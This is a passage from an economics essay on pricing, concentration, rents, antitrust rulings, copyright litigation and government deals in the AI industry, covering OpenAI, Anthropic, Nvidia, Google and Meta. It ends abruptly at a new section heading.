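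To tell whether OpenAI's prices are predatory, we would need to compare the price of an answer with the cost of producing it, as Leslie wanted McGee to do for Standard Oil's kerosene. The company's total spending combines that cost with the cost of research. In their Minnesota Law Review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) guess that OpenAI spent about $5 billion a year running its models for users, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. If they are roughly right, OpenAI was charging more than its running costs. But their figure for running costs comes from a 2024 press report, and OpenAI has since made what The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) calls "aggressive price cuts".

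### What buyers have gained

AI developers usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from these charges and a smaller part from subscriptions.

Goldstein and Salib use two OpenAI models to illustrate how fast token prices have fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens a customer sent to o3, then its most capable public model. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, a better model, at $1.25. Goldstein and Salib date the o3 price to January 2025, but OpenAI released o3 in April, so the eightfold fall took about four months. The price per million tokens the models produced fell less, from $40 to $10.

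Prices kept falling in 2026. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contract discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That $600 million, roughly 3.5 per cent of its third-quarter sales, is a fair first guess at what its customers saved. In the mill example, the price fell only when rivals copied the mill. Anthropic's cuts also came while several companies were competing for the same customers.

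However, customers care about the price of finished work rather than the price per token. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a customer can pay less per token and still pay more per task. On the other hand, a model that completes a task its predecessor would have failed gives the customer more for the same price. A good price index would track the cost of completing the same task to the same standard, but published price lists don't include that cost.

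The best-known estimate of consumer surplus from AI comes from survey results that the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported in 2025. On average, Americans would want $98 to give up generative AI for a month. Multiplied by twelve months and about 82 million users, this gave a surplus of about $97 billion for 2024, many times what the leading developers earned from those users.

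This is good evidence that users gained more than the companies did, but weaker evidence of exactly how much, because people tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. The survey also left out anyone who lost work to AI, and it predates most of the systems that now do whole jobs for businesses. No single company can take credit for the $97 billion, because if ChatGPT had disappeared in 2024, most of its users would have switched to a competitor and lost only the difference in value between the two.

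### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of it and Google 13.4 per cent. Together they had invested about $51 billion, and Lichtenberg calculated that they had a paper profit of about $260 billion, more than three times what Anthropic raised from the sale.

Founders and employees did even better. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) repeats a comparison by the financier Steven Rattner. At the close of the first day's trading, about 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, while the poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had a combined wealth of $432 billion. The share price fell 8.5 per cent the next day, which left the shares worth less than the families' combined wealth.

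Those who own most of an AI company's gains do not necessarily control it. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters but no right to any profit. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the directors. Critics of Carnegie and Rockefeller could assume that the man who got rich from a company also ran it, but anyone assessing Anthropic has to ask separately who gets rich and who is in control.

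Share prices reflect what investors expect, so the gains are largely a forecast. To return 5 per cent a year on $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would need to earn $75 billion a year. With a profit margin of 10 per cent, that would require sales of $750 billion, about eleven times its rate in the third quarter. With a margin like Nvidia's, it would require only about twice its current sales. Investors who paid $83 must have expected enormous growth, high margins or some of each. The share price would be the same whether they were counting on better models or weaker competition.

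### Will a few developers keep the market?

High margins are easier to keep in a market with few sellers. The economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra argue that AI has a built-in tendency towards concentration. According to Akimitsu's summary, they attribute it to economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent. A company that has paid for a big model can serve one more customer cheaply and use the same model for many purposes, while a newcomer has to pay the full cost of a model before it sells anything.

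The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If training a model costs $1 billion and answering each question costs almost nothing, two companies that each train a model will together spend nearly twice as much as one company serving all their customers.

Goldstein and Salib answer that training costs are small compared with the market. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million and mention a speculative $1 billion for GPT-5, while OpenAI's revenue is more than $13 billion. A market of that size could pay for several such models. Their argument is good for single training runs, but it understates the cost of staying ahead. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025. Goldstein and Salib attribute developers' losses mostly to research and growth, but a company that must repeat its research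 every year to keep up should count that research as a cost of competing.

They also argue that following the leaders is cheap. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model six months later would still cost about $600 million. But performance also improves very slowly as compute increases. A 2020 paper they cite, led by Jared Kaplan, found that a model's error in predicting text fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. A follower that used a tenth of the compute would therefore make an error only about 12 per cent larger. It could have a slightly worse model, six months late, for about $60 million.

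Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in late 2024 for a little over $5 million, excluding earlier research. V3 was much better than GPT-4 and slightly behind OpenAI's best model of the time. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, reports that many people believe DeepSeek trained a model partly on the output of OpenAI's o1. If followers depend on copying the leaders' answers, following will stay cheap only as long as the leaders cannot stop them.

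A 12 per cent larger error may matter a great deal or hardly at all. Someone who wants a letter translated will not notice. A bank that wants a computer program checked overnight may find that only one of the models can do it. Goldstein and Salib accept that a leader can charge monopoly prices for whatever no open-weight model can yet do. They expect each advantage to be short, since open-weight models have usually been about six months behind. But a six-month lead can be worth a lot in a market growing this fast. Anthropic's sales for the second and third quarters of 2026 came to $28.5 billion, more than twice what OpenAI had earned in the whole of 2025.

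The lead in AI has changed hands. Goldstein and Salib count four companies with a plausible claim to the best model in the past two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly sales in the second quarter of 2026, but by the third quarter OpenAI was growing slightly faster than Anthropic. Google invented the transformer, the design behind most current models, and had more money and computers than either of them in 2017, but it did not keep the market to itself. This is strong evidence against a natural monopoly. It is much weaker evidence against Korinek and Vipra's argument, because the lead can change hands in a market of only four companies.

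How concentrated the AI industry appears depends on what is measured. Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 1,150 for AI models, which corresponds to about nine companies of equal size. American authorities call a market highly concentrated only above 1,800. But the index covers only use on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between models, so it excludes the millions of people who open ChatGPT out of habit. It also gives tokens from cheap and expensive models equal weight.

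The index would probably be higher if it were based on revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI, with quarterly sales of $17 billion and $10 billion, would alone push it above 1,800 unless all other developers together earned more than about $19 billion in the same quarter. This estimate is rough because the two companies count sales differently. Still, income can be concentrated in far fewer companies than the equivalent of nine that share use.

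Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a company's popularity will keep competitors out of the market. On the older theory, a company with more users would collect more data, use it to train a better model and attract even more users. They reply that developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a simulated environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A company can build such environments without any customers. They add that the profits from some market power can pay for innovation, as the miller's three-year lead paid for her mill, and recommend that governments leave the market alone for now.

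They limit their argument to AI models, leaving out chips and cloud computing, where Akimitsu finds more concentration. The three biggest cloud companies have 63 per cent of their market, and one company supplies about 86 per cent of the specialised chips for AI.

### When a chip margin is a rent

A landowner can collect rent indefinitely because nobody can make more land. Nvidia's margin could come from similar scarcity, from better chips, or from both. A hypothetical chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, a gross margin of 75 per cent. A rival's chip costs the same to make but does half the work. If anyone could make unlimited numbers of the rival chip, competition would bring its price down to $10,000, and buyers would pay up to $20,000 for the better chip because it replaces two of the rival's. So $10,000 of the $30,000 margin comes from the better design, and the other $20,000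 comes from a shortage of both chips.

The first $10,000 is an innovation profit, and some of it has to cover the cost of the design. The $20,000 is a scarcity rent. Unlike a rent on land, it should shrink in time, because high prices encourage people to build more factories. Some of the $20,000 may be a quasi-rent that pays for the factories.

Nobody can split Nvidia's real margin this neatly, because nobody knows what rival chips would cost if they were plentiful. But there is evidence for both parts. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. If these bottlenecks explained the whole margin, however, the memory makers and TSMC would probably collect most of the money. The size of Nvidia's share suggests that its designs and software are also hard to replace.

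Nvidia's own plans are also ambiguous. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. Orders on that scale give suppliers a reason to build new factories, but they may also leave less capacity for competitors such as Google, which has its own chips. Nvidia expects its gross margin to slip to 71 or 72 per cent in the next quarter. If the margin keeps falling as supply grows, that will suggest much of it was temporary.

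Anthropic's accounts contain a clearer case of scarcity. The company said that compute rented at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The suppliers of the more expensive compute have not invented anything extra. Part of the difference pays for flexibility, but suppliers can probably charge a large part of it because they have chips available when others don't. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute had cost 12 per cent less, Anthropic would have had no operating loss.

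Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 4 December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the figure. If he is right, compute deserves less weight, and a good part of a leading developer's advantage consists of ideas. Any profit from those ideas looks like innovation profit. Ideas also spread through publications and employees who change jobs, which supports Goldstein and Salib's view that a lead will be short.

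But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. And a developer needs compute to serve its customers, however cleverly it trained the model. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, which suggests that it does not expect algorithms alone to be enough.

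Better algorithms should make compute less scarce, since each task needs less of it. The AI Now Institute argues that the cloud companies win either way. If compute stays scarce, they control the supply, and if models become more efficient, their costs fall and people use AI more. This prediction is too confident, because a cloud company that bought chips at today's prices would lose money if compute became cheap faster than demand grew.

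A site with an electricity supply may be the closest thing to land in the AI industry. Akimitsu reports that a new power station in the United States typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years. A company that already has power for a data centre can fill the building with each new generation of chips, so it could keep an advantage over its competitors simply because it holds a scarce site.

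### Will AI companies keep more than the railways did?

American railway owners captured only a small part of the benefit their lines created. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, thinks the owners of AI infrastructure may keep a much larger share. He mainly means Microsoft, Google and Amazon, together with the developers they finance. He gives several reasons, some better than others.

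Kshirsagar expects AI companies to collect more as their customers succeed, because they charge for use, as railways did, but no regulator limits their rates. Yet a price per token works much like a price per ton, so a law firm that saves a million dollars with a million tokens pays the same as a student who uses as many and saves nothing. The seller can take a share of the law firm's gain only if it can charge the firm more, and competitors make that difficult. Big customers do negotiate private contracts, however, where price differences would be easier to hide.

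The deals between cloud companies and developers are better evidence for his conclusion. AI Now reported in 2025 that Microsoft was entitled to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, like a railway taking a share of a farmer's harvest. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic have a similar effect, because they rise in value with its expected profits. But these arrangements capture gains from developers, not from the law firm.

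Kshirsagar's next reason is that AI companies can see which of their customers' applications send the most requests, and so work out which ideas are succeeding. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and might learn things that help their competing products. This shows that the cloud companies have the opportunity, but not that any of them has used it. Railways also knew more about their customers than Kshirsagar acknowledges. They could pay Standard Oil a drawback on its rivals' barrels only because they knew whose barrels they were carrying.

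The infrastructure owners can also compete with their customers, which railways seldom did with farmers. This step is the hardest to dispute, because Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon has its own Nova models. Their shares in Anthropic reduce the conflict only a little. If Amazon's models took $100 of profit from Anthropic, Amazon would bear about $15 of the loss through its shares and keep all of its own gain.

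Kshirsagar adds that the big cloud companies dominate the developers they finance, though this was truer when he wrote. Anthropic has promised to pay Google about $121 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion over the next several years, whether or not it uses the compute. But these sums make up only about a quarter of Anthropic's commitments, and much of the rest is for its own data centres. Goldstein and Salib also point out that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate.

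His last reason is the short life of AI chips. He thinks a bankrupt data centre full of two-year-old Nvidia chips would be almost worthless to a newcomer whose rivals had the latest ones. But the chips' short life is also bad for their owners. A railway that had laid the only track through a valley could rely on it for forty years, whereas a cloud company must replace its chips every few years, and each time a competitor has a chance to buy better ones. Only companies with a lot of cash can keep doing this, as Kshirsagar says, so short-lived chips may protect the richest few from everyone else but not from one another.

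Kshirsagar also says that open-weight models might prove him wrong. Anyone with suitable computers can run one, so its developer cannot raise the price later or watch what every user does with it. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of use on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Akimitsu. Even if the programmers who use OpenRouter are not typical customers, a developer that raised its prices sharply would risk losing many customers to models that cost little more than the compute to run them. Kshirsagar therefore wants governments to support open models, for example by giving the public access to compute.

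Open-weight models threaten developers' margins much more than chip makers'. Someone who runs a free model still has to buy or rent chips, and if free models lead more people to use AI, demand for chips will grow. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish their open-weight models.

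## Court records on excluding rivals and using other people's data

A company's accounts show what it earned but rarely how it treated its rivals. A court can order the company to hand over its contracts and its executives to testify under oath. American judges have long used these powers to apply a rule much like the distinction between captains of industry and robber barons.

### A rule from the burglar alarm business

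The rule comes from a 1966 case against Grinnell, a maker of sprinklers and plumbing supplies. Grinnell controlled three companies that ran central stations, where staff received signals from customers' alarms and sent out guards. Together they had 87 per cent of the market for stations that met insurers' standards. In the Supreme Court's opinion, reprinted by FindLaw, Justice William Douglas set two conditions for an unlawful monopoly. A company must have monopoly power, and it must have gained or kept that power deliberately rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

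Grinnell's companies met both conditions. In 1906 and 1907 they divided the business among themselves by territory and type of alarm. The largest, ADT, bought 27 other alarm companies. It cut its rates where it had competitors, raised them where it had none, and threatened firms that were thinking of opening a station.

The Grinnell rule covers the private agreements that Burton Folsom's test misses, but it mostly does not cover political influence. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, did not forbid a campaign by railways for laws that would hurt trucking companies. Folsom would call the water miller who persuaded the lord to ban copying a political entrepreneur, but her lobbying would probably be legal under the Sherman Act.

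### Google had the best search engine and paid to keep others out

Google is a harder case than Grinnell because it had a superior product and also excluded rivals. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that Google had innovated consistently and built the best search engine. Google handled 80 per cent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent by 2020. But in 2021 it paid Apple, phone makers and others more than $26 billion to make it their default search engine, nearly four times all its other search costs. Mehta ruled that these contracts were exclusive in practice and that Google had used them to keep its monopoly unlawfully. He also found that Google had charged advertisers more than a competitive price for text ads.

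A search engine improves by recording which results people click on, so each default placement gave Google data for improving its results and denied that data to competitors. Some of Google's later quality probably came from searches it had paid to keep away from rivals. When exclusion has helped improve a product, a court cannot neatly separate the product's quality from the exclusion.

Google appealed, and *PPC Land's Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss (2026)* describes Google's argument that Apple and others chose the best product. The evidence for this is quite good. In 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the default in Firefox, but users drifted away and Mozilla went back to Google. Microsoft's Bing is the default on Windows computers, yet Google handles 80 per cent of the searches on them. Microsoft offered Apple all the advertising revenue from a Bing default,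 but Apple still expected to earn less than it did with Google.

These examples show that people preferred Google, but not how much of its lead came from the defaults. If people would have used Google anyway, it is hard to see why it paid $26 billion. Google replies that it was sharing revenue with the companies that sent it searches. That explains why it paid something, but not why it required phone makers to leave other search engines off new phones.

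Nobody can observe what would have happened without the contracts, and an economist who testified for Google said that nobody could specify it. Historians have the same difficulty with the railway subsidies, but a judge has to decide the case anyway. Under a 2001 ruling against Microsoft, the government needs to show only that the conduct "reasonably appears capable" of helping to preserve the monopoly. The reasoning is that a company that broke the rules should bear the uncertainty it created. This is a sensible way to settle a lawsuit, but a company can lose without the court establishing how much harm it did.

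The remedy depends more heavily on that evidence. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that a more drastic remedy requires a stronger causal connection. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google may keep paying for defaults, but not under exclusive contracts, and it must share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. The judgment lasts six years, and most of it took effect in February 2026.

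Both sides want changes. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports the states' complaint that Google can still "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that Google and the Justice Department asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

### Chatbots in the Google judgment

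No witness at the first Google trial, in 2023, described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing on remedies did. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead.

Mehta found the market for generative AI "highly competitive". New companies kept entering, funding was plentiful, and no model stayed ahead for long. Yet OpenAI had estimated its own share of the American market at about 85 per cent in December 2024, almost the same as the share of Grinnell's alarm companies. Mehta did not have to decide whether OpenAI was a monopolist, but his findings suggest why similar shares can give companies different degrees of market power. In 92 of the 115 cities where ADT operated, customers had no other approved station. ChatGPT's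 users could open a rival chatbot in the same browser, and by March 2025 the newcomer DeepSeek was receiving about 50 million queries a day.

The judge still extended the remedies to AI, because chatbots do some of what search engines do and he didn't want Google's dominance to carry over to it. Google cannot make exclusive contracts for its Gemini app, and AI developers can qualify for its search data if they plan to compete with its search engine. OpenAI might benefit a good deal, since it once asked Google for access to search results and Google declined.

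Google objects that these products did not exist when it signed most of the contracts, and that their market, which the judge called highly competitive, needs no help. It has a point about OpenAI, whose chatbot was much more popular than Gemini. But the judge was trying to restore competition in search, where OpenAI was the newcomer.

### Meta and the missing monopoly

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, accused Meta of buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to avoid competing with them. If so, Meta did something similar to what ADT did. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta had no monopoly, so he did not decide whether the purchases were unlawful.

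The FTC had described a market for keeping up with friends, in which Facebook and Instagram had only small competitors. Boasberg found that Americans now spent just 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, as they might on TikTok or YouTube. Once he counted those two companies as competitors, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

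The decision may well be right about the market in 2025, but it does not address the earlier history. Even if Meta bought a rival in 2012 to avoid competing with it, Meta could still have won the case because TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018. The FTC is trying to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

Timing would be an even greater problem in AI. The FTC's lawsuit took five years to reach a verdict, and the lead among AI developers has changed several times in less time than that. Even when an agency wins, the company's structure may not change. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three attempts by American agencies to break up big technology companies, all unsuccessful.

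The Grinnell rule is also of little use when no company has a monopoly. Suppose four developers compete fiercely, none excludes the others, and each has a system that can break into computer networks. None of them would violate the rule, and more competition might only add a fifth developer with the same dangerous capability.

### Learning from books and stealing them

Mehta also refused to make Google give website publishers more choice over how it uses their content, because that was unrelated to its unlawful contracts. Writers and artists who object to the use of their work in AI have mostly relied on copyright law instead. In the United States, a company that copies a work without permission can argue that the copying was fair use. Judges then consider four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the company copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

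The best-known settlement came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and threw away the paper. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on books and scanning the purchased books were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He compared the authors' complaint about training to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

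Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. Many of the pirated books did not qualify for payment, often because nobody had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so damages at trial could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026.

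The $1.5 billion, or $3,000 a book, is the price of having acquired the books illegally, not a measure of what a book is worth to an AI developer. If Anthropic had bought a second-hand copy of each book for $10, it would have spent less than $5 million. On Alsup's reasoning, it could have trained on all of them lawfully, and the authors would have received nothing from the second-hand sales. Alsup judged Anthropic largely by how it acquired the books, although the effect on authors of a model trained on them would be the same either way.

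Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court gave more weight to market effects. In *Kadrey v. Meta* he ruled that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, but only because the plaintiffs had argued their case badly. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can produce endless competing works and so weaken the market for the originals. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, since a teacher cannot turn one pupil into millions of writers. He treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of the training, whereas Alsup had condemned such downloads separately.

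A third judge had already ruled against an AI company. Ross Intelligence copied summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, to train a competing search tool. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that this was not fair use. He allowed an immediate appeal. But Thomson Reuters had also refused to sell a licence to Ross, a small rival, which closed before the case was decided.

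European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs belonging to the agency Getty Images, because the model did not store them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that this counted as copying.

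Some owners have settled and granted licences instead. Universal Music made a deal with the AI music company Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music did the same with Udio's competitor Suno the next month. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, partly because ChatGPT could reproduce its articles almost word for word. In 2025 a judge let the newspaper's main claims go ahead.

AI developers can fairly say that a model learns general patterns from public material, that training on a book doesn't take it away from anyone, and that users get something new. Writers can fairly reply that a company took their work without paying and used it to compete with them. The hand millers also lost their trade to a better machine, but their rival didn't need their work to build it. If a model helps someone write a computer program, its use of a novelist's prose looks harmless. If it writes cheap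 novels in her genre, her own work is helping to replace her. One model can do both, so the training alone doesn't show whether the use is harmless.

### What one page is worth

Even if writers deserve payment, it is hard to say how much. Suppose 1,048,576 people have each put one page of writing online. A model trained on one page is worthless, but each doubling of the number of pages adds $10 million to its value. Going from one page to all of them takes twenty doublings, so the full model is worth $200 million.

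If one person refuses to take part, the model loses about $14 of its value. The other pages teach it nearly everything that the missing one would have. Larger groups have more power:

| Who refuses | Developer's loss | Loss per person refusing |
|---|---|---|
| One person | $14 | $14 |
| Half of them | $10 million | $19 |
| Nine in ten | $33 million | $35 |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | $66 million | $64 |
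| Everyone | $200 million | $191 |

A developer bargaining with people one at a time would pay nobody more than $14, the value each page adds. It could probably pay much less, since the pages are already written and the writers may have no other buyer. Even if it paid everyone $14, the writers would receive only about 7 per cent of the model's value, and the developer would keep $186 million without tricking or threatening anyone.

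This does not prove that the developer owes the writers $191 each, because the pages would make no model without its computers and engineers. Each side could claim the whole $200 million by threatening to leave. Researchers who try to value data often use the Shapley value, which is the average of what a participant adds across every possible order of joining. With a single developer that nobody can replace, this formula also gives each writer about $14. It would give the writers more if several developers could do the same job, so their share depends on competition as well as on what they contributed.

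Meta made a version of this argument in *Kadrey*, saying that none of the authors' books individually had any economic value as training data. That may be true, and it would be just as true of every other book in the collection.

Large collections do have prices. OpenAI's licence for News Corp's newspapers was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Google reportedly agreed to pay about $60 million a year for posts on the discussion site Reddit, though the people who wrote the posts got no share of the fee. These prices show what a company can charge when it controls access to many people's work, but not what any of those people should have received. The judges disagree about whether a lost licence fee counts as harm. Bibas counted damage to a possible market for training data, but Chhabria thought this was circular, because a fee is lost only if the law required one.

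The same problem arises with personal data, where copyright is not at issue. MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which users say Facebook's monopoly let it take their data without compensation. To win damages, they would presumably have to show what Facebook would have paid them if it had faced more competition. In the example above, a developer facing no monopoly claim pays $14 or less.

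### Bargaining together

Individuals who have no bargaining power might do better as a group. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate with AI developers over payment, how developers may use the data and what developers must report. Members would also try to stop developers from getting the same material without a licence.

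Vincent and colleagues start from an old problem in economics. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and people who produce it need some protection to earn a living. Copyright and the difficulty of extracting what is useful from a large amount of text have each provided part of that protection. Vincent and colleagues think AI is removing the difficulty. They fear that most of the value of information will then go to the few companies with enough capital to exploit it, and that other people will stop producing it.

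Their remedy is deliberately less competitive than an open market. Writers who agree on a price and refuse to sell below it act much like the oil refiners who agreed to limit output before Standard Oil took them over. American antitrust law could treat these writers as a cartel, so the proposal includes government "safe harbor" rules to protect such groups. Workers' unions already have such an exemption, but the law usually treats a freelance writer as a business.

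A group also has to include nearly everyone. In the example, half of the writers acting together could threaten the developer with a loss of only $19 each, hardly more than one writer could threaten alone. The temptation to leave grows with the size of the group. If 99 per cent of the writers refused to sell, one more page would be worth almost $1,400 to the developer, and some members would surely sell at that price. Owners of scarce material, such as recent news or specialised medical records, have a better chance because other people's pages cannot replace theirs.

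Developers may also need new human writing less than they did. They already have copies of much of what people have published, and they can train on the output of other models. If Goldstein and Salib are right that progress now comes mainly from training models on problems in simulated environments, a writers' strike would do less damage with each year that passes. It would still hurt a developer whose customers wanted current news.

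Vincent and colleagues doubt that ordinary regulation would be an adequate alternative to their proposal, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. They also doubt that open models would spread power widely while the best models remain private and running any model takes capital. Their point about political influence weakens their own proposal, since the same politicians would have to grant the safe harbours. A company with enough influence to block a tax on data could probably block an exemption for writers too.

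Payments could also protect the largest developers from competition. Anthropic could afford $1.5 billion, but a university or a new company could not. If every developer had to make a similar payment before training a model, writers would earn more, but fewer companies could compete for their work. Lower fees for small developers might reduce this problem, though someone would have to decide which developers counted as small.

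## Public records of AI companies' dealings with government

American courts seldom punish a company for asking the government to restrain its rivals, so evidence of what AI companies ask for and get comes from budgets, contracts, lobbying reports and campaign filings rather than court cases. These records can partly separate three kinds of dealing that Burton Folsom's label "political entrepreneur" lumps together. A company may seek a favour, as the water miller did when she asked the lord to ban copying. It may receive a favour it never asked for, as a farmer does when the state builds a road past his fields. Or it may sell to the government as it would to any other customer.

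### Tax breaks, land and power

States compete for data centres mainly with tax breaks. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, exempts the equipment inside them from sales tax. According to the state legislature's audit commission, the exemption saved companies $928 million in the year to June 2023. In most of the state, any company can qualify by investing at least $150 million and creating 50 jobs, which in practice limits the exemption to large companies.

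A company that meets these conditions gets the tax break without having to seek a favour. Amazon, however, did seek one in 2023, when it promised to invest $35 billion in Virginia by 2040 and the state agreed to extend the exemption for companies investing on that scale. The audit commission had estimated in 2019 that about 90 per cent of the exempt investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption. If so, the policy worked for Virginia. But many of those data centres would presumably have gone to another state with a similar offer, so the country gave up tax revenue partly to change which state they were built in.

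A deal to supply electricity can include a subsidy that appears in no budget. In August 2025 Louisiana's regulators let the utility Entergy build three gas-fired power stations, at a cost of about $3 billion, largely to supply a Meta data centre. Meta agreed to pay for 15 years, but such stations usually run for 30 years or more. If Meta leaves when its contract ends, Entergy's other customers may have to pay the remaining cost.

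*AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, by Schneier and Sanders, describes how officials in Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township accepted a settlement that let them build. The developers sought no public money and used a legal right open to any landowner, though few landowners could have afforded this lawsuit.

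Schneier and Sanders still think opponents of data centres are focusing on the smaller problem. American companies are spending about $750 billion on data centres in 2026, only half the size of the market for business software. The companies hope to capture much of the value of whole industries, and blocking a data centre in one town does nothing to prevent that.

### Selling to the government

The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that AI companies wanted subsidies and steady government contracts because their ordinary business was losing money. The best-known contracts are too small to make much difference to the leading developers. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's sales were nearly $200 million a day.

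Civilian agencies paid almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google asked for 47 cents. The companies presumably hoped that officials would get used to their products and later pay full price. A startup with an equally good product could not easily have matched these prices.

A big customer can also punish a supplier. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Folsom's categories don't cover a company that loses government business by refusing a condition, or the pressure on competitors who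 saw it punished for refusing.

### Shares and tolls

The Trump administration has also taken direct stakes in parts of the industry. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of that money was grants that Intel had already been awarded under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which Congress passed to bring chip factories back to the United States. Intel had not sought the government as a shareholder, but it was in a poor position to refuse because Trump had called for its chief executive to resign two weeks earlier.

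Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025 it extended this rule to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. That August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China in exchange for export licences. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent.

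At Nvidia's usual margin, $100 of these sales would cost about $25 to supply. The government would take another $25, leaving Nvidia with $50. Nvidia certainly sought this permission, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for it in person. But it is odd to call the permission a favour when the government itself had blocked the sales. The arrangement is more like the tolls on the medieval Rhine, except that the state collects the toll and a rich company pays it. It also gives officials a financial reason to approve sales that may be dangerous, and taking a quarter of the price does not remove any threat that Chinese access to a chip poses to American security.

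### Who gains from export controls

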